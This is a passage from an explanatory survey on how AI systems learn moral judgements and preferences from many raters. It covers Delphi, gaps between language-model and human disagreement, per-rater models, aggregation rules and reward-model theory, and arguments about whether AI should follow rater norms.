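The groups' ratings shaped the models. GPT-4o-mini scored responses for emotional awareness, and models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those tuned on conservatives' ratings. Models tuned on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those tuned on Black participants' ratings. Liberals and White participants had given lower marks for emotional awareness, so perhaps models learn more from stricter raters. The results also depend on how GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness, which may be closer to one group's view than another's. A less toxic model also doesn't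 necessarily represent its raters more fairly.

### Delphi

Delphi is the largest attempt to learn everyday morality from crowd judgements. Jiang and colleagues released it in 2021 and described it in a journal in 2025. They trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million judgements that they assembled from four existing datasets. A user types in a situation, and Delphi answers with a phrase such as "it's rude" or "it's okay".

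The Norm Bank contains far fewer independent human answers than entries, because the researchers generated many entries automatically, for instance by combining actions with different contexts or by reversing a judgement and marking the result as wrong. They turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the answer "no, it is kind".

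Delphi handles context fairly well. It labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was right on 92.8% of held-out examples, while OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 79.5% when given no examples.

The 92.8% appears to come from a test of 1,000 examples, in which three crowdworkers judged whether each of Delphi's answers was plausible and the majority decided. An answer could therefore count as correct even if one of the three objected, and in a contested case two opposite answers might both have passed. Many of the cases also seem to have been easy, because Delphi reached 86.9% in another test after training on only 0.1% of the data. Its accuracy shows that a model can learn what these raters mostly agree on, but we can infer little from it about cases that divide them.

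The raters were mainly educated, white Americans, and some of Delphi's mistakes reflect this. For example, it labels eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive. The researchers tested for social bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 identities in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements overall, and 6.1% of those about people's wealth or class. It rejected only 0.2% when the statements said that people *should* have the right, so it may have treated some of the original statements as descriptions of how the world is.

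Researchers disagree about whether anyone should build such a system. Jiang and colleagues discuss the objection that morality is too individual for a machine to learn. They reply that moral systems have much in common across societies, and that Delphi is meant to describe judgements, not to prescribe what is right. They do not consider Delphi ready to be an authority on people's daily decisions. But a user who reads "it's wrong" is not told that this is a prediction about a particular group of American crowdworkers, and can easily mistake it for advice.

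Jiang and colleagues also argue that learning from examples reduces the influence of researchers' own values compared with writing rules. That is plausible, although the researchers still chose the datasets and counted neutral judgements together with positive ones when measuring accuracy. They also added their own values to correct Delphi's biases. A version trained on extra questions about social justice rejected 0.7% of the human rights statements, down from 1.3%. Adding ten explicit moral rules in another version raised accuracy by 3.7% on questions written to provoke bad answers, but lowered it by 2.0% on ordinary Norm Bank questions.

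### Do language models reproduce the spread of views?

Delphi gives one answer to each question, but developers can ask a modern language model the same question many times and see how often its answer changes. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compares this variation with disagreement among people. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong, with 51,776 verdicts from other users. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword the dilemmas to make models less likely to recognise them.

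They gave each dilemma to a model as many times as people had judged it, about 32 on average, and calculated

$$\Delta = |P_{\text{people}} - P_{\text{model}}|$$

where $P_{\text{people}}$ is the share of people who found the action acceptable and $P_{\text{model}}$ is the share of the model's answers that did. The best single models had an average gap of 0.25. A "council" that drew its answers from several models reduced this to 0.22.

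Models were close to people when nearly everyone agreed. When people were evenly split, the gap between models and people was about 0.34 for OpenAI's GPT models and 0.30 for the council. A gap of 0.34 could mean that a model gave one verdict 84% of the time when people divided 50–50. Chance explains some of this gap but not most of it, because with about 32 answers on each side, even a model that matched people perfectly would show an average gap of about 0.10 on such a dilemma.

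The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. The researchers sorted the values in people's and models' explanations into 60 kinds. The ten most common made up 82% of the models' mentions but only 35% of people's. Nine of the ten were the same for both, so the models mostly repeated the values that people mention most. Autonomy alone accounted for 22% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's.

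A single human rater would also tend to repeat a verdict, so there is no particular reason to expect one model's repeated answers to resemble the views of a crowd. Prompting the models to answer as someone of a certain age and gender did not solve the problem. Including a set of values in each prompt, drawn at random according to how often people mention them when discussing that topic, worked better. Russo and colleagues report that this improved the match with people's verdicts by 64%. The models could evidently produce less common views, but seldom did so by default. However, the method needs a large collection of people's reasons, and it reproduces the views of whoever supplied them.

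*Who Gets the Kidney?* found a similar pattern in 14 choices between kidney patients. People chose against the majority 17.3% of the time. When each language model answered the same questions 60 times, only 0.2% to 6.2% of its answers went to the minority option. Some models also had different priorities from people. When two patients differed only in their number of dependants, most people favoured the one with more, but Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with fewer. Training models on a small set of human decisions brought their choices closer to people's and made them more likely to express indecision, though still not in the same way as people.

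A hospital committee that used a model to gauge public opinion would not learn that about one person in six disagrees with the majority if the model almost always picks the majority's option.

The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025 and range from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since released much stronger ones, so the size of the gap may be different for the models of 2026. It may also depend on how researchers question the models. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) argue that what a model treats as relevant may depend on whether it has to choose a label or can give advice freely, and on whether it gives its verdict before or after its explanation.

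A close match between averages can also hide a difference. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared ratings of a person's character in four versions of a story in which the person either disclosed something or kept silent. The average ratings from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, correlated at 0.92 with people's. But people generally thought better of those who spoke up, while Llama rated the person almost the same for staying silent (4.09) as for disclosing publicly (4.08).

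### Modelling each rater

Developers can train a model to predict what each rater would say, rather than hope that one model's answers will vary as people's do. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) tried this in *Learning Moral Diversity*, using 35,108 tweets and 23 trained raters. Most tweets had three or four raters, who marked which of five moral concerns, such as care or fairness, the tweet expressed. For fairness, they could choose a virtue (fairness), a vice (cheating) or neither. These labels record how people read a tweet, not whether they agree with it.

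In the simpler version of the method, BERT turns tweet $i$ into a list of 768 numbers, $h_i$. The model converts the list into three scores, one for each option, and adjusts them for rater $j$:

$$s_{ij} = Wh_i + b + B_j$$

All raters share $W$ and $b$, and the three numbers in $B_j$ measure how readily rater $j$ uses each option. The probability of an option is proportional to $e$ raised to the power of its score.

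Suppose Rosa and Samir read a tweet whose shared scores are 0.5 for virtue, 0 for vice and 1.0 for neither. Without adjustments, "neither" is the most likely label, at 51%. Rosa sees fairness in many tweets, so her adjustments are +0.6 for virtue and −0.6 for neither, and the model gives her a 55% chance of choosing "virtue". Samir's adjustments are −0.6 for virtue and +0.6 for neither, and the model gives him a 72% chance of choosing "neither".

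These adjustments are the same for every tweet, so they can represent only the general leaning in the four-part sum. In the more flexible version, each rater has a separate set of 768 weights and three adjustments, which the model applies to a shorter summary of the tweet. This version can also represent a particular response, such as Rosa seeing fairness in tweets about pay but not in tweets about policing.

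The researchers tested both versions on new tweets, using an F1 score that runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed labels and false alarms.

| Model | Average F1 score for individual raters' labels |
|---|---|
| Same prediction for every rater | 62.6 |
| Three adjustments for each rater | 66.8 |
| Separate weights for each rater | 72.8 |

Random slips can't be predicted on new tweets, so the gains show that the raters differed in consistent ways. The largest gains were for purity, authority and loyalty, the concerns on which raters agreed least. Much of the simpler version's gain seems to come from how often each rater uses each label, since Ren and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the learned adjustments with those frequencies. The flexible version must have learned something more, but this may partly reflect the topics each rater worked on. Some raters never labelled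 a tweet in common, so differences between their tweets could be mistaken for differences between the raters.

The method also works only for raters whose labels it was trained on. It has no weights for a new user, who would have to label some tweets first. And many applications need a single label for each tweet. When Ren and colleagues averaged the predictions for all 23 raters to get one, the flexible version matched the raters' merged labels much less well than an ordinary model did, although it was the best at predicting each rater's own labels.

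## Whose view wins when the ratings are combined?

A system that has to give one answer to people who disagree needs an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many people's judgements into one decision or ranking. Different rules can produce different answers from the same judgements.

In the worked example from Cappelen and colleagues' investment game, two people divide 1,000 kroner. Person 1's fair income is 500 for a strict egalitarian, 667 for a liberal egalitarian and 800 for a libertarian. Suppose that 43.5%, 38.1% and 18.4% of people hold these ideals, as estimated for the Norwegian students, and that everyone ranks the three divisions by how close each is to their own ideal.

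| Ideal | Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 43.5% | 500 | 667 | 800 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 38.1% | 667 | 800 | 500 |
| Libertarian | 18.4% | 800 | 667 | 500 |

(Liberal egalitarians put 800 ahead of 500 because it is 133 kroner from their ideal, while 500 is 167 away.)

If the division with the most first choices wins, person 1 gets 500, although 56.5% of people rank that division last. If people vote on two divisions at a time, 667 beats 500 by 56.5% to 43.5% and beats 800 by 81.6% to 18.4%, and 800 also beats 500.

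The *Borda count* gives a division two points for each person who ranks it first, one for each who ranks it second and none for each who ranks it last. The totals for every 100 people are:

- 500: 43.5 × 2 = 87.0
- 667: 43.5 × 1 + 38.1 × 2 + 18.4 × 1 = 138.1
- 800: 38.1 × 1 + 18.4 × 2 = 74.9

So 667 wins again. Averaging the ideals gives yet another answer:

$$0.435 \times 500 + 0.381 \times 667 + 0.184 \times 800 \approx 619$$

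Nobody thinks 619 is fair, and it would lose a vote against 667, because only the strict egalitarians are closer to it.

The shares are uncertain, and the true share of strict egalitarians could easily be 55%. If the other two groups shrank in proportion, 500 would have most of the first choices and would win both of its head-to-head votes. The Borda count would still choose 667, by 130 points to 110. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats each of the others head to head. Without 800 on the list, the Borda count would choose 500.

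### What a pooled reward model learns

Developers often pool all their raters' comparisons and fit one Bradley–Terry reward model to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this amounts to a Borda count. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as which rater gave the answer. The Borda count of option $a$ is then its average rate of winning:

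$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons in which people choose $a$ over $b$, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of options. The reward model scores $a$ above $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count. The proof assumes that the data are unlimited, that people compare every pair equally often, and that the model can give any option any score.

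The reason is that the best-fitting model predicts the right total number of wins for each option, though not the right number against each opponent. An option's predicted wins rise with its score, so options that win more often get higher scores. Fitting the model to the three divisions gives these predictions:

| Comparison | People who choose the first division | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
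| 667 or 500 | 56.5% | 67% |
| 667 or 800 | 81.6% | 71% |
| 500 or 800 | 43.5% | 54% |

The model reverses the last comparison. This would do no harm if the system could always propose 667, but training penalises the system for moving too far from its reference version. If that version almost never proposes 667, the system mostly has to choose between 500 and 800, and training will favour 500 even though the majority prefers 800.

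Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that a Borda count can give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the population with 55% strict egalitarians, 667 wins if everyone reports honestly. If 30 of every 55 egalitarians claimed to prefer 800 to 667, their favourite would win with 110 points, against 100 for 667 and 90 for 800. But if all of them did so, 800, the division they like least, would win.

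### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose that, out of 100 people, 60 prefer answer A by 1 point of utility each and 40 prefer answer B by 5 points each. Choosing A gains the majority 60 points in total and choosing B gains the minority 200, so B has the higher average utility. This calculation assumes that a point means the same for everyone. People's choices can't confirm that, and some philosophers and economists doubt that it makes sense to compare utility between people.

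If everyone always chooses the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model gives A the higher score and training favours A.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. After training on their feedback, the chatbot mentions the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, while poorer students may not find out how they could afford university.

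No learning method can reliably avoid this using pooled comparisons alone. The same 60–40 split would appear if the majority felt strongly and the minority mildly, in which case A would have the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They also prove that pooled learning does rank options by average utility when people's departures from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every option. Pooled learning therefore works despite most ordinary noise, but it can fail when an option matters far more to some people than to others.

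Giving less weight to extreme preferences is not always a fault, because a rule that maximises average utility could let a few people with very intense views decide for everybody. Siththaranjan and colleagues say this could be dangerous.

Noise in people's choices can even help a reward model detect strong preferences. Suppose each person's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model, with the same gaps of 1 and 5. People in the majority then choose A only 73% of the time, while people in the minority choose B more than 99% of the time. Overall, A wins 44% of the comparisons, so the reward model correctly scores B higher. But if everyone's gaps were three times as large, people would almost always choose the option they prefer. A would then win 57% of the comparisons, and the model would again score A higher.

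### How much average utility can a system lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the result can get when people answer with this kind of noise. The *distortion* of a training method is the highest average utility any system could achieve, divided by the average utility the trained system achieves, in the worst case. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number $\beta$ sets how decisively people choose the option they value more.

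Suppose $\beta$ is 5. A fifth of people value option A at 1 and all other options at 0, while everyone else values A at 0 and the other options at 0.1. The small group nearly always chooses A, and the large group chooses it 38% of the time, so A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The other options also split evenly against each other. The choices therefore look random, even though A has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others has only 0.08.

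Gölz and colleagues use a similar example to prove that, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

This is about 2.5 when $\beta$ is 5. The proven bound for the Borda count is weaker: the square of that figure, or about 6.4.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the lower figure. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in more than half of people's comparisons. Its guarantee still holds when developers limit how far the system may move from its reference version, whereas the distortion of reinforcement learning from human feedback can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. Direct preference optimisation, the method Ali and colleagues used to tune chatbots, has the same weakness.

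The exponential result comes from a case like the missing 667. Most comparisons involve an option that the reference version almost never produces. The reward model fits those comparisons well but fits a rarer comparison, between two other options, poorly. The system then has to choose between those two options.

These are worst cases, and the proofs don't show how often similar cases occur. Nash learning doesn't always protect a strong minority either. In the 60–40 example, Nash learning also picks A if everyone always chooses the answer they prefer.

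### When the model contradicts everybody

Voting theorists often judge a rule by *axioms*, which are conditions that they think any good rule should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested reward models against two of them:

- *Pareto optimality*: if every rater ranks one option above another, the combined ranking should too.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if a reward function of the permitted kind could agree with the majority on every pair of options, the combined ranking should be the one that function gives.

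The Borda count always meets the first condition but can fail the second, as it did with 500 and 800. Ge and colleagues argue that the Borda count is impractical for training AI systems, because a reward model has to use the features of answers to score ones that no rater has seen. They study models in which the reward is a weighted sum of features, and prove that the Bradley–Terry model and many similar methods can then fail both conditions.

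An invented example shows how a model can go against a unanimous view. Raters compare bonus schemes that differ in how much extra they pay for output, from 0 to 2, and in whether the employer explains the result. For 70% of raters, extra pay and an explanation each have a weight of 1. For the other 30%, extra pay has a weight of −1 and an explanation has a weight of 0.5. All the raters compare schemes A, B and C in every combination, and developers then use a model fitted to these comparisons to score two new schemes, D and E.

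| Scheme | Extra pay for output | Explanation | Score for 70% of raters | Score for 30% of raters | Fitted model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Yes | 3 | −1.5 | 1.15 |
| B | 1 | Yes | 2 | −0.5 | 0.58 |
| C | 0 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D (new) | 1 | No | 1 | −1 | 0.58 |
| E (new) | 0.6 | Yes | 1.6 | −0.1 | 0.35 |

Every rater prefers E to D, but the model scores D higher. All three original comparisons split 70–30, so the model puts B exactly halfway between A and C. The only weights that do this are 0.58 for extra pay and zero for an explanation, even though an explanation is the one thing that all the raters like.

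Nobody had compared D with E in this example. Ge and colleagues prove a stronger result using the same three combinations of features. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they add a variant of each option. Every voter prefers the variant of the last option to the original, but the fitted ranking still places the original above the variant.

A rule that uses only which option the majority prefers in each pair can secure majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues prove that any such rule must sometimes violate Pareto optimality if it produces a weighted sum. They designed a more complicated rule that meets both conditions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm that developers can run on real, incomplete data. It violates the two conditions less often than a Bradley–Terry model with weighted features, but how to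 run it efficiently with many options is still an open question. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) mentions another fix, which reweights the Bradley–Terry fit so that near-copies of an option don't distort the result.

A model that overrules a unanimous preference is hard to defend. Majority consistency is more debatable because it requires the system to choose A in the 60–40 example, no matter how much the minority loses.

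### What one comparison per person leaves out

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* showed that one comparison per person is enough to learn a population's mean weights, and that those weights are enough to find the option with the highest average utility. This differs from the results of Siththaranjan and colleagues and of Gölz and colleagues because Ge and colleagues assume that everyone's weights have the same overall strength and that researchers can ask about any combination of features. Someone who cares little about A and B must therefore care a lot about something else, which other questions will reveal. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold for ordinary training data.

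Even on these assumptions, one comparison is not enough for a developer who also wants to avoid inequality. Such a developer might score each option $x$ by

$$\text{mean}(x) - \alpha \times \text{standard deviation}(x)$$

where both are taken over people's utilities, and $\alpha$ sets how much inequality counts. Suppose half of the population values option X at 1 and the other half values it at −1, while everyone values option Y at 0. Both options have a mean of 0. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, X scores −0.5 and Y scores 0, so Y is better. But comparisons between X and Y split 50–50, as they would if nobody cared which one the system chose.

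In theory, asking each person for a second linked comparison would solve the problem, and so would asking a single question about whether one option is *much* better than the other. Response times can also carry information about how strongly people feel, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026).

### What each rule needs, and whom it favours

Developers who don't want to settle disagreements with a pooled reward model can use several other rules. The table applies each rule to the 1,000 kroner, this time allowing amounts between the three ideals where a rule can use them.

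| Rule | What it needs | Person 1's income | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most first choices | Everyone's favourite | 500 | The largest group, even if most people rank its favourite last |
| Pooled reward model | Comparisons, without raters' identities | 667 | People whose favourite is many others' second choice |
| Highest average utility | Strengths of preference that can be compared | 619 or 667 | People with strong preferences |
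| Protecting the worst-off | Comparable strengths, and a way to define the groups | 650 | The people who would lose most, however few they are |
| A distribution of answers | How common each view is | 500, 667 or 800, at random | Each group in proportion to its size |
| Personalising | Information about each user | No single answer | The user, but not other people affected |

*Averaging utilities* gives 619 if people's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from their ideal, as in Cappelen and colleagues' model, and if everyone cares equally about fairness. It gives 667 if dissatisfaction grows in proportion to the distance, so people who agree on averaging can still disagree about the result.

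A simple version of this rule averages the weights that people give to features. In *Computer Says I Don't Know*, Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021) cite 2018 work by Noothigattu and colleagues as an example of averaging people's preferences into one profile, and warn that this can neglect marginal views. Similar feature-based models also exist for kidney allocation, for which Flanigan and Si cite a 2020 paper by Freedman and colleagues.

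Martinho and colleagues wanted an AI system to be uncertain about morality. They adapted an idea from moral philosophy that someone unsure which moral theory is right should weigh each theory's verdict by how likely that theory is to be correct. They replaced that likelihood with the share of the population that holds each view. To find the views, they fitted a *latent class model*, a mixture model in which each type of person has its own weights. Their data were 1,584 choices by 99 Dutch car commuters about transport policies, which could change vehicle tax, travel time, injuries and deaths.

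The model divided the commuters into three classes. About 65% wanted improvements on all four counts, 22% cared mostly about travel time, and 14% cared mostly about tax. The system then scored policy $a$ by

$$V(a) = \sum_t P(t)\,V_t(a)$$

where $P(t)$ is the share of people in class $t$ and $V_t(a)$ is the utility of the policy for that class. When the researchers generated 5,000 random pairs of policies, this system disagreed with one that used a single set of weights for everyone in only 85 cases, or 1.7%.

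The small difference is not very surprising. Each class's utility is a weighted sum of the same four consequences, so the total is also a weighted sum of them, with averaged weights. The method is therefore closer to averaging than Martinho and colleagues suggest. The combined ranking of policies was also much closer to the largest class's ranking than to the other two.

Averaging weights across classes can also give more influence to people who answer more consistently, even if they don't feel more strongly. A random utility model measures preferences relative to noise, so these people get larger weights.

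*Protecting the worst-off* gives person 1 an income of 650, if dissatisfaction depends only on distance from one's ideal. Strict egalitarians and libertarians are then equally far from their ideals, and any change would make one group worse off. The answer would be the same if libertarians made up only 1% of the population, which may seem generous to a small group with an unusual view.

A milder version sets a floor below which nobody's welfare may fall. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) compares this rule with others, using the preferences of 2,387 people over chatbot responses. Maximising total welfare and the standard training method both harmed some of these people. The floor prevented this but lowered average welfare, and a stricter floor lowered it more.

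Keeping a distribution of answers avoids having to choose one view over another. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a range of possible scores, which is wide where raters' answers conflict. They tested the models on a dataset in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, without labelling which was which for the models.

The test used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one 25.1% of the time. A model that scored each response by the bottom of its range did so 13.4% of the time, and was only slightly less accurate about helpfulness. Using the bottom of the range is a way to protect whoever likes the response least. The conflict in this test was between two sets of instructions, so the method may work less well when people's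 values differ.

A system can also give different answers in proportion to how many people support them. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) studies rules that set each answer's probability from the share of people who hold each ranking. Pooled comparisons may not reveal those shares, because two opposite camps can produce the same even splits as a population spread across every possible ranking.

If a system gives each answer as often as people gave it, minorities have some influence over many cases, but two people in identical situations may get different decisions. If the proportions are based on only one answer from each person, the system will also reproduce people's careless mistakes.

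*Personalising* would have solved the problem with the admissions chatbot, because poorer students could read about the grant without bothering anyone else. But it can't settle how to divide 1,000 kroner between person 1 and person 2, because the same division applies to both.

Personalising and keeping a distribution are both forms of *pluralistic alignment*, which means designing AI systems to serve or represent people with different values instead of one average person. Sorensen's (2025) dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, gives three definitions of a pluralistic model. Its experiments cover systems that adopt a particular person's values, produce many valid answers instead of repeating one, or match how a population's answers vary. The usual instruction-following training made language models worse at all three, but a different training method improved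 both pluralism and instruction-following.

Sorensen also wrote short descriptions of each rater's values, inferred from examples of that rater's judgements. The descriptions kept more than 70% of the information in the examples that helped predict the rater's other judgements. Grouping raters by these descriptions predicted their answers far better than grouping them by demographics. This fits earlier studies, which found that people of the same gender or race often disagree. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group may therefore do better to group people by their judgements than by demographics.

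### What compromise do people want?

Researchers have also asked people how they would combine conflicting preferences. In Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, participants played a manager choosing one drink to serve to two guests. They could see how much each guest would like each of four drinks, as in this example:

| Drink | Less satisfied guest | More satisfied guest | Total | Product |
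|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Second | 5 | 8 | 13 | 40 |
| Third | 4 | 11 | 15 | 44 |
| Fourth | 2 | 12 | 14 | 24 |

Someone who wants the largest total would serve the third drink, and someone who wants the guests equally satisfied would serve the first. The *maximin* rule selects the second, because it is best for the less satisfied guest. Across many such choices, maximin best described participants' decisions, although maximising the total also fitted them to some extent. Participants moved towards the largest total when the researchers told them that they were players in the task themselves.

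Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared the total with the *Nash product*, which multiplies people's gains instead of adding them. If group $a$ has size $b_a$ and gains $u_a$, the two rules choose the proposal with the highest

$$\sum_a b_a u_a \qquad \text{or} \qquad \prod_a u_a^{\,b_a}$$

Participants chose the "best compromise" between three healthcare proposals that affected three groups of equal size. In one scenario, a proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, while another proposal cut it by $51 for everyone. The first proposal has the larger total savings, 203 against 153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 against 10,201, because a very small gain for one group greatly reduces the product.

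When the two rules led to different proposals, people strongly preferred the one with the larger product, but the rules' results differed in only about 17% of randomly generated scenarios. Language models' choices differed from people's in important ways.

The product also depends on the baseline from which researchers measure gains. If every group were going to save $100 anyway, and the researchers included that in the gains, the first proposal would have the larger product as well as the larger total. A developer who used the rule would have to choose a baseline, and people may disagree about that too.

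Both studies suggest that many people would accept a smaller total to avoid leaving somebody with very little, but the studies don't agree on a formula. In the drinks example, the Nash product selects the third drink and maximin selects the second. Moore and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which participants preferred maximising the total to protecting the worst-off. The wording of their own study may have influenced the answers, since asking for a "compromise" could encourage people to choose something moderate.

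Participants in both studies saw everyone's gains as numbers on a common scale, but developers who combine moral judgements have no such numbers. To apply maximin to the 1,000 kroner, they would have to know whether a strict egalitarian objects to 800 as much as a libertarian objects to 500, which they can't learn from rankings of the three divisions.

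## Should an AI system follow the norm that the ratings reveal?

If 95 out of 100 raters would give Ana £60, the developers of a program that sets bonuses know what those raters consider fair. There is a simple argument that the program should do as the raters would. It has to follow some standard, and the developers shouldn't impose their own because they have no special authority on moral questions. People's judgements are the evidence available.

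The first step is mostly right. A chatbot that answers millions of questions can't refer each one to a person, and refusing to answer also helps some people more than others. The program, however, could show the employer several divisions and leave the choice to a person.

At least one large developer accepts the second step. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company doesn't want its models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, since OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But developers' lack of authority doesn't give raters any. Nobody elected the raters, and most of them will never have a bonus decided by the program. Developers also keep a good deal of control, because they choose the raters, the cases and the aggregation rule. Gabriel adds that developers would have to decide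 whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical, which is also a moral decision.

The third step causes the most trouble, because good evidence of what people think may be poor evidence of what is right.

### When most raters share a prejudice

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to the Delphi project, describes a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close to the true weight. Anyone could check that with a scale, but there is no such check for moral questions. The paper's example is prejudice against Roma people, which a majority holds in some parts of Europe. A model trained on ratings from those places could learn that discrimination is acceptable, and adding more raters from the same places would not correct the error.

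This should also worry someone who thinks that moral questions do have correct answers. Suppose each of 101 raters independently has a 60% chance of judging a case correctly. The majority will then be right about 98% of the time. If a shared prejudice lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Developers can't tell from the ratings which situation they are in, because about 60% of raters agree with each other in both.

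Another defence treats the ratings as measures of utility. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most total good, so a car that maximised the utilities Kim and colleagues inferred from the Moral Machine might seem to act rightly by definition. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) rejects this defence because those utilities measure only what respondents prefer. Maja's weight of 1.5 for saving someone young describes her choices but doesn't show that saving a young person does more good.

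Gabriel gives further reasons not to take preferences at face value. People sometimes want things that harm them, or want to control how others live. They may also expect little because they have never had much, so Ben might call £40 fair only because he has always earned less than his colleagues. Developers could try to use the preferences people would have if they were well informed, but a well-informed person can still be malicious. Developers would also have to decide how to correct people's actual preferences, so they could no longer claim to be just following the data.

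### Choosing principles fairly

A fair procedure can justify a decision without proving it correct. When people with equal claims draw cards, as Rawls suggested, the result doesn't show that the winner deserved more, but the others have no good reason to complain.

Gabriel applies similar reasoning to AI. He thinks the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. He argues that even someone who had found the true theory could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and argument, so building it in would mean imposing it on them. He describes three ways to find principles that people could endorse.

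One option is to start from principles that people accept for different reasons. Rawls called this kind of agreement an *overlapping consensus*. Gabriel's main candidate is human rights. One person might support them out of a belief that human life is sacred, another because they are part of a contract between citizens and the state, and a third because they have protected people in practice. Rights against violence have wide support but leave most decisions open, including how to divide a bonus. Rights to goods such as health care would give an AI system more guidance, but fewer people support them.

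Shared words can also make a consensus look wider than it is. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including "justice and fairness", but also substantial disagreement about what they mean. Rosa and Samir could both sign a document that called for fairness while meaning different things by the word.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) found the same problem with truthfulness. The study analysed short answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But some people who asked for it wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views. The answers averaged only 40 words, so people may hold values that they didn't mention. To find a real consensus, researchers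 would need judgements about cases where different meanings of a principle lead to different answers. They would also need to check that people still endorse the principle after seeing it in use.

A second route is to ask what people would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their place in society or their own moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe. More tentatively, he suggests they would want opportunities for human control and might require AI to benefit the worst-off most. Judgement data can't test these claims directly, because impartial spectators have nothing to gain but still know their own moral beliefs, so a libertarian can still choose as a libertarian. The data could help by showing how much different outcomes matter to the people who would live with them.

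The last route, combining people's views by a fair rule, depends most on judgement data and faces all the difficulties of aggregation. Gabriel also points to theorems by Kenneth Arrow and others showing that any rule for consistently combining individual rankings must violate at least one mild condition of reasonableness.

People may disagree about which of these procedures is fair, so Gabriel's approach doesn't remove the need for moral judgement. It can still make a decision easier to accept, since people often accept the result of an election they have lost. But a properly conducted vote would not excuse a program that discriminates against Roma people. Gabriel argues that AI may need constraints against oppressive practices even where a society widely supports them. These procedures may therefore work best together, with rights limiting what a vote can decide.

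### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that the target for an AI system should be standards suited to its role, not preferences. They think everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards.

For example, a program that proposes bonuses for the whole warehouse acts somewhat like an arbitrator, so it should treat Ana and Ben impartially. A chatbot that helps Ana prepare for a meeting with her employer acts as her adviser, so it should help her argue for £60 even if most people would give her £50. Developers who trained both systems on one pooled ranking of divisions would miss this difference.

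Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that current training confuses judgements about a particular norm with overall preferences. A rater asked which of two responses is better may choose the friendlier one while thinking the other is fairer. Their approach therefore requires asking narrower questions, such as whether a division treats either worker unfairly, and asking the packers and their employer as well as online raters. It also requires evidence that the packers and their employer would accept the resulting standard.

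Agreement is hard to secure, though. If Ben can't afford to lose his job, he may agree to a standard he thinks is unfair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda, not as a decisive argument. Developers would still need a way to proceed when negotiations fail.

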